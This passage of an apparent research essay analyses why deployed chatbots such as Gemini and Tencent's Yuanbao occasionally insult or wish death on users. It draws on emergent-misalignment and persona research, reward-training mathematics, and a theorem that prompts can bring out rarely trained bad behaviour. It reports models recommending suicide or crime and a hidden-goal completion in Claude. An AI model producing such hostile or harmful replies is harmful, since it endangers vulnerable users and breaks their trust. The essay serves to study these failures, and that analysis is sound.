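| Company logs | What the model received and wrote, if the company stored it all | How often the same conversation would turn hostile |
| Reruns of the conversation | How likely the hostile reply was | How many other conversations carry the same risk |

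Shaffer Shane and colleagues regard shared links as highly reliable because users can't doctor them. That is true of the visible text, which makes the Gemini case hard to dismiss, and the AI Incident Database kept the link in its entry. But the link left the model version uncertain, and MSPoweruser reported only that it seemed to be Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google also controls the page, so its plan to block the chat threatened the best public evidence.

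The link also caused some confusion. PPC Land reported that several users "independently verified" the incident, and that all three of Gemini's draft answers contained harmful content before the assistant switched to a message about crisis services. Notebookcheck, however, had counted two harmless drafts. The two accounts may describe different moments, because PPC Land was also reporting on the continued chats. Screenshots of those chats could easily be mistaken for new cases.

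In the coding case, EyeShenzhen (2026) describes a screenshot of the full conversation, but there was no link, so the evidence comes mostly from Tencent's statement. Tencent had no reason to clear a user who had provoked the insults, so its claim that the user did not provoke them is more credible than the rest. It did have an interest in saying that no employee was involved and that the error was rare. Nobody outside the company can check its logs to confirm that no employee was involved. The logs could show that the error was rare only if Tencent had searched many other conversations, and it did not say that it had.

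A company could estimate how many cases it is missing by comparing two lists of complaints. Many chat apps have a button for marking a bad answer. Suppose that 200 users report hostile replies with the button and 30 post theirs publicly, and that six of those 30, or 20%, also used the button. If the same share of everyone who noticed a hostile reply used the button, the 200 reports are 20% of the total, and about 1,000 users noticed one. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of those turn up in a second catch.

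The estimate is too low if people who complain in one way are more likely to complain in the other. That seems likely. In the Gemini case, for example, the person who posted the chat on Reddit had also reported it to Google, according to Morales. The method also misses every hostile reply that the user did not notice or recognise as hostile, which only a search of the logs could find.

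## What do rare hostile replies show about what the model learned?

Unless a software fault caused it, a hostile reply is sampled from the probabilities the model learned in training. People have explained such replies in four main ways. Google called Gemini's wish that its user would die non-sensical, which treats it as noise. After Yuanbao insulted the coding user, an industry analyst suspected that the insult came from abusive remarks in the training data. The Gemini chat reminded one reader of a science-fiction AI that finally snaps, and several research groups have studied such hostile characters in language models. Other readers thought Gemini had misread the quiz and was giving an example of abuse.

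More than one of these readings can be true, since a model can learn a villain's voice only from text. But they lead to different predictions about where hostile replies should appear, how they should be worded and whether the same conversation would produce another one.

### Noise

Gemini's reply was too structured to be noise, if noise means random words. It began "This is for you, human. You and only you." It then called the reader a waste, a burden, a drain, a blight and a stain, in five accusations of the same form. Stray word choices, each made independently, would not produce that pattern.

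Sumedha Reddy told CBS News that she had never seen anything so malicious and "seemingly directed to the reader". The message addressed its reader, but it contained nothing about her brother, his course or his question, so it could have been addressed to any user.

In a looser version of the noise reading, the model sampled an unlikely abusive opening by chance and continued in the same tone. This explains the replies' fluency and their use of "you", since people usually write abuse in the second person. The wording would then show how the model writes abuse, but not why it wrote any.

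A temporary breakdown might also produce malicious answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a little extra training on answers and code written by people, some of it harmless and some faulty. After five to ten training steps, the model became slightly incoherent and started giving malicious answers, and the two problems were strongly correlated. Among versions that were incoherent less than 5% of the time, the rate of malicious answers was below 1%.

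If Gemini had broken down in this way, some garbled text should have appeared near the insult, but its earlier answers were ordinary and the insult was fluent. A model can also be malicious and still coherent. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers were coherent.

### What reward training leaves behind

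According to the residue reading, the model learned abusive language from human writing during pretraining, and post-training made it rarer without removing it. A standard result shows how much post-training reduced it.

To train an assistant, developers often first train a separate model on people's choices between pairs of replies, so that it can give any reply y a score r(y), called the reward. They then adjust the assistant to raise its average reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if reward were all that mattered, the best model would always give the single highest-scoring reply. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the original model.

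For a given conversation, let P₀(y) be the original model's probability of reply y, and P(y) the new model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

KL(P ‖ P₀) = Σ_y P(y) × log(P(y) / P₀(y))

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

J = Σ_y P(y) × r(y) − β × KL(P ‖ P₀)

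The number β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best P, define a new distribution:

P*(y) = P₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of P₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all replies, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

r(y) = β log P*(y) − β log P₀(y) + β log Z

If we put this into J, the terms with P₀ cancel, leaving

J = β log Z − β × KL(P ‖ P*)

Z does not depend on P, and the divergence is never negative, so J is largest when P = P*. The new probability of a reply is therefore proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). Korbak and colleagues interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar proof and notes that the result was already known in research on control as inference.

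Dividing the formula for a hostile reply h by the formula for a polite reply g removes Z:

P*(h) / P*(g) = P₀(h) / P₀(g) × e^((r(h) − r(g))/β)

If the hostile reply's reward is 10β lower, training multiplies its odds by e^(−10), which is about 1 in 22,000. The table assumes that the odds of abuse were 1 in 1,000 in every conversation before training. The last column is for an assistant that sends two billion replies a day.

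| Reward gap | Odds fall by a factor of | Odds after training | Hostile replies per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5β | 148 | 1 in 148,000 | 13,500 |
| 10β | 22,000 | 1 in 22 million | 91 |
| 15β | 3.3 million | 1 in 3.3 billion | 0.6 |
| 20β | 485 million | 1 in 485 billion | One every eight months |

No finite gap reduces the odds to zero, but developers can choose a target that does. Korbak and colleagues describe a rule that a dialogue system must never curse. The target gives every reply containing a curse a probability of exactly zero and leaves the relative odds of all other replies unchanged. They add that a language model may be unable to match such a target exactly. A model that calculates probabilities with exponentials can only approach zero, although a filter on finished replies can block every curse it recognises.

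The formula also explains why the surviving abuse would be well written. Two insults with the same reward keep their original relative odds, so a fluent one stays far more likely than a clumsy one.

The likelihood of abuse after training also depends on the subject of the conversation. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the formula for a fixed prompt, so it applies to each conversation separately. If abuse was 100 times more likely in one conversation than in another before training, and the reward gap is the same in both, it remains 100 times more likely afterwards. Yuanbao's insults to the coding user fit this well, because programmers sometimes write "get lost" to beginners. Gemini's message fits less well, because people rarely call someone a stain on the universe in response to a question about grandparents.

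### How closely real training follows the formula

The formula describes the best possible result of training, which real training only approximates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. Both methods keep the model near the original, but stopping early may not produce exactly the odds in the formula.

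Training also samples replies from the model, so very rare replies are hardly ever rewarded or penalized directly. If the hostile rate has already fallen to one in a billion and training samples ten million more replies, there is about a 1% chance that any of them is hostile. Training can still lower the rate indirectly by rewarding politeness in general.

The reward may also be wrong. Korbak and colleagues point out that a reward model only approximates what people want and that training can exploit its errors. If a reward model scored a cold, well-written insult as if it were a frank answer, training would raise the insult's probability. Nobody outside the companies knows the reward gaps for Gemini's or Yuanbao's insults, so outsiders can't use the formula to estimate how often those insults occur.

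### When a small remainder is enough

A result by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, concerns what a prompt can do with a behaviour that training has made rare. They treat a model's distribution as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = α × P_bad + (1 − α) × P_good

If the share α of the bad part is above zero, however small, and some other conditions hold, there is provably a prompt that makes the model behave almost entirely like the bad part.

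The proof relies on how a prompt changes the weights. Suppose each sentence in the prompt is typical of the bad part, and let d be the average logarithm of the ratio between the sentence's probability under the bad part and its probability under the good part. After n such sentences, the odds in favour of the bad part have grown by a factor of roughly e^(nd). If α is one in a billion, the odds become even after about 21 sentences when d is 1, and after seven when d is 3.

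The theorem assumes that the bad part remains distinguishable from the good part however long the prompt is. It also assumes that every sentence has a true score from −1 to +1 for the behaviour in question, and it measures behaviour one sentence at a time. In tests on Meta's LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues found that a model moved closer to a badly behaved version of itself as the prompt grew. They also report preliminary signs that reward training makes the bad part easier to distinguish, which would shorten the prompt needed to elicit bad behaviour.

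The theorem is about deliberate attacks and proves only that such a prompt exists. Nothing in the public record suggests that the users in the known cases typed one. The Michigan student's questions mentioned abuse, but a textbook question about abuse is typical of well-behaved text and should barely change the odds of a hostile reply. For the theorem to explain Gemini's reply, something else in the conversation would have to resemble hostile writing.

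### A hostile character

On a more specific reading, a model learns whole characters along with words. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a persona as the traits, values and style that stay consistent across one speaker's documents. Working out who is speaking makes the next words easier to predict, so pretraining should favour models that do it.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) builds a general account of assistants on this idea. On this account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. A hostile reply could therefore come from a different character or from a flawed version of the Assistant.

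The most striking evidence for this comes from emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, and in a peer-reviewed version in 2026, that training a model to write insecure code also made it express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain that a malicious or careless person would be likely to slip security holes into a customer's code, so training on such examples makes the model more likely to adopt that kind of character, along with its other traits.

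Wang and colleagues extended the experiment by training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, or of bad advice on subjects such as health, law or car maintenance, and then testing it with 44 unrelated prompts. When a user needed cash quickly, a version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting money. Training on correct answers in the same fields had no such effect.

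To find what had changed inside the model, researchers used a tool that splits its internal activity into 2.1 million features, each linked to certain kinds of text. Ten features had the most control over the bad behaviour. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary training text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the altered models behave better. Several of the other nine are linked to sarcasm.

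In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, a simpler way to do something similar. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers compare the model's average activity on replies that show a trait with its average on replies that don't, and use the difference as a direction for that trait. Marks and colleagues report that the "evil" direction breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

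Work in 2026 traced these characters to pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) raised misalignment in well-behaved models to as much as 62% by strengthening single features. They searched a million web documents for the text behind those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained a model only on third-person stories about human characters and found that the assistant picked up the characters' habits.

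### How often did the unaltered models misbehave?

In most of these experiments, researchers had to intervene strongly before a model turned malicious. In one example from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B went from 0.0% misaligned answers to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. In *The Assistant Axis*, three open models gave harmful answers to harmful questions 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when asked directly, and 65.3% to 88.5% of the time when the prompt also assigned them a character likely to comply.

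One model gave harmful answers without being prompted to. OpenAI keeps a helpful-only version of GPT-4o for internal tests, trained to answer every request, including requests for cruel insults and instructions for self-harm. On Wang and colleagues' 44 prompts, 7% of its answers were misaligned. In about half of those, a user had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life, and the model recommended suicide and gave detailed instructions. Most of the rest were unrequested lists of insults or reckless instructions.

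| Model | What researchers changed | Bad answers before | Bad answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Training on risky financial advice | 0.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B | A prompt assigning a harmful character | 0.5% to 4.5% | 65.3% to 88.5% |
| GPT-4o, helpful-only | Training on harmless human-written data | 7% | Up to about 21% |

The rows use different questions and different definitions of a bad answer, so their scores aren't comparable. A score of 0.0% doesn't rule out rare failures.

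The helpful-only model is the closest published match to the known hostile replies. Its behavior suggests that an assistant trained to be cruel on request may also be cruel when nobody has asked. The fault was narrow, since the model did not behave badly across the test as a whole. Extra training on harmless data made the same few faults more common but mostly added no new kinds. Gemini and Yuanbao are public products with filters, and there is no sign that either company trained them to comply with every request, so their insults probably had another cause.

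### Does the character reading fit the known cases?

The word "human" is the best evidence that Gemini was writing as a character. People rarely call each other "human" in insults, but robots and computers in fiction often address people that way. Marks and colleagues describe something similar in Claude Opus 4. They started its hidden draft with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence by saying the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training had given Claude that goal, and they think the model was drawing on fictional AIs.

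Morales wondered, apparently as a joke, whether Gemini was tired of doing the student's homework. Marks and colleagues take seriously the related possibility that a model that portrays its Assistant as human-like may also portray it as resenting menial work it never agreed to do. But a great many students paste in long lists of questions, so if boredom with homework were enough to produce hostile replies, they should be common.

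The experiments in *The Assistant Axis* also count against the character reading in these cases. The three models stayed close to their usual character when users asked for practical help, technical explanations or edits, which is roughly what the known victims wanted. The wording of the latest user message also predicted a model's position on the axis better than it predicted the change from the previous reply. If Gemini works the same way, the garbled last prompt deserves more attention than the 20 or so before it.

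Qwen 3 32B was about as far from the Assistant when prompted to play an angel as when prompted to play a demon, but it gave harmful answers more often as the demon. So moving away from the Assistant does not by itself make a model hostile, and a conversation would have to move it in a particular direction to produce a threat.

Bad behaviour also depends on the question. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that narrow training made models more misaligned on some test questions than on others. A model's internal activity on a question before that training could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards. An assistant with a latent hostile character might therefore show it on a few subjects and never on others.

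### An example without quotation marks

The misreading account holds that the model was answering the wrong request. *Why is Gemini telling the user to die* suggests that Gemini was giving an example of abuse. A reader who commented under Morales's article had the same idea, and added that the example had arrived without quotation marks or an introduction. Under a heading such as "Example of verbal abuse", most of the message would be an acceptable answer to a question about how people mistreat the elderly. For example, "a burden on society" is something an abuser might say to an old person.

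The opening fits badly, though, because an abusive carer would not call an old person "human". The last prompt also contained true-or-false statements about households and social networks, neither of which called for an example of abuse.

The model may instead have continued the pasted text as a document, because a quiz full of stray labels makes it less clear who is speaking and what should come next. But a quiz would most naturally continue with another question, not the speech Gemini wrote.

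Similar guesses can be made about Yuanbao's cases. A model that treated the coding conversation as a forum thread might continue it with an irritated reply. The software had to caption the New Year picture just after Xiang had complained, so it may have taken its wording from the quarrel instead of the greeting. Tencent's explanation, that the model went wrong while processing several turns of dialogue, is closer to this account than to any other.

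A hostile reply caused by a misreading would be a failure of understanding and would show nothing about hostility towards users. It would still show that the model can write convincing abuse, which anyone can confirm by asking it to write some for a play.

### What each reading predicts

| Reading | Where hostile replies should appear | How they should be worded | If the same conversation runs again |
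|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | On any subject | In no common style | Almost always an ordinary answer |
| Residue of human text | Where people often write abuse | Like human abuse in that setting | More often hostile in quarrelsome settings |
| Hostile character | After messages that move the model away from the Assistant | In one voice that continues into later replies | Hostile whenever the messages bring out the character |
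| Misread context | After text about abuse, or text with no clear speaker | Like an example or the next part of a document | Often hostile until somebody makes the request clearer |

Rerunning a conversation is the best test of the misreading account, which places the cause in the conversation's text. Reruns hardly separate noise from residue, because under either account a rerun would usually produce an ordinary answer. Comparing the topics of many hostile replies would be more useful for that. Noise would be the better-supported account if the replies were spread across topics in proportion to traffic, and residue if they clustered in programming help and relationship advice.

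The further death wishes in the continued Gemini chats don't support the character reading over the others, because every reading predicts that a model will write more death wishes once the chat contains one.

### One reply, or a tendency?

Saying that a model can produce a reply is a much weaker claim than saying that it tends to. The first claim is almost trivially true, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. When Angell and colleagues sampled Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly, it could produce a harmful answer to most of the requests, but for many of them it rarely did.

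A single hostile reply shows that its probability was above zero, but it is weak evidence of how high that probability was if we heard about it only because someone posted it. Suppose the chance that a homework reply contains a threat is either one in 1,000 or one in 100 million. If a tester decides in advance to check one reply and it contains a threat, that result is 100,000 times likelier under the higher rate, which is strong evidence for that rate. If an assistant sends a billion homework replies and somebody posts a threat, the post doesn't help us tell which rate is right, since both make at least one threat practically certain.

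Several hostile replies in the same voice are stronger evidence about what the model learned than a single one. Suppose that one in 20 hostile replies would sound like a contemptuous machine if they came from human abuse in general, and that four in five would if the assistant had a hostile character of that sort. A single reply in that voice would then be 16 times as likely if the assistant had that character. If five hostile replies from unrelated conversations all had that voice, the result would be about a million times as likely.

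To show what the model learned, the five replies would have to be a fair sample, ideally from a company's logs. Journalists prefer replies that sound like a film villain, so published cases would probably share that voice even if most hostile replies did not. Users who fake a reply might also copy a famous one.

The known cases differ in style. Gemini denounced its user in grand terms. Yuanbao sounded like a bad-tempered colleague in January and put an obscenity about someone's mother on a greeting card in February. Two insults are too few to rule out a stable hostile character in Yuanbao, but they do not suggest one.

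By contrast, Google's Gemma model tends to produce frustrated replies. They appeared in most of the long conversations in which Soligo and colleagues kept rejecting its answers. Nobody has published comparable figures for unprovoked insults.

### Hidden character, trained trait or neither?

Some findings support the view that a hostile reply reveals a hidden character. These models have features for villains that come from pretraining, and strengthening those features makes a polite assistant malicious. *The Assistant Axis* found that the main direction it identified already existed in the models before post-training, and concluded that post-training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant.

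However, a model can portray a character without that character being its hidden self. Marks and colleagues describe two opposing pictures. In the first, called the masked shoggoth after a monster from horror fiction, the model has its own aims and plays the Assistant only because that serves them. In the second, the model is like an operating system running a simulation, and the Assistant is a person inside it. A message wishing a user dead might expose the model's real character in the first picture. In the second, it would mean that the simulation briefly went wrong or ran another character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely characters explain an assistant's behaviour. One hostile message fits both pictures and gives the first no special support, because an agent skilled enough to hide its aims from its developers would have little to gain by insulting a student.

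Marks and colleagues also warn that research on characters may be biased, because features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those formed in post-training. If so, researchers would keep finding familiar villains and miss anything new that post-training created.

A hostile reply could also come from a trait of the trained Assistant itself, as seems to be the case with the helpful-only GPT-4o. Post-training might create such a trait by accident. Marks and colleagues argue that training an assistant never to express emotion, such as frustration with users, could teach the model that the Assistant is frustrated and hiding it. They predict this from their theory and don't report an experiment that tests it. Such a trait should appear in many conversations where users are annoying, and become more common after the training that caused it.

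The reply may reveal neither. An unlikely opening or a misread quiz could produce Gemini's entire message without any lasting disposition behind it. The low rates and the lack of a common style support this view, but a trait that only rare conversations brought out would also produce low rates.

The reward formula suggests a way to tell whether a hostile reply is left over from pretraining or is a trait that post-training taught. A developer can calculate the probability of the exact reply, in its original conversation, under both the final assistant and the model before post-training. A lower probability under the final assistant means post-training partly suppressed the reply, while a higher one means post-training made it more likely. The earlier model would need the conversation formatted as text it can continue, such as a transcript with labelled speakers, and the choice of format could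 affect the result.

Checking the model's internal features could add to this evidence. If a toxic-persona feature was already active while the model processed the pasted quiz, the quiz text had probably moved the model towards a hostile character. Activity that began only after the first hostile words would show little, because such features respond to hostile text whatever caused it. Google could run both checks on the November 2024 version of Gemini if it still has the model. Outsiders can run them only on open models whose developers also released the version from before post-training, such as Gemma 2 27B, and none of the three documented insults came from one of those.
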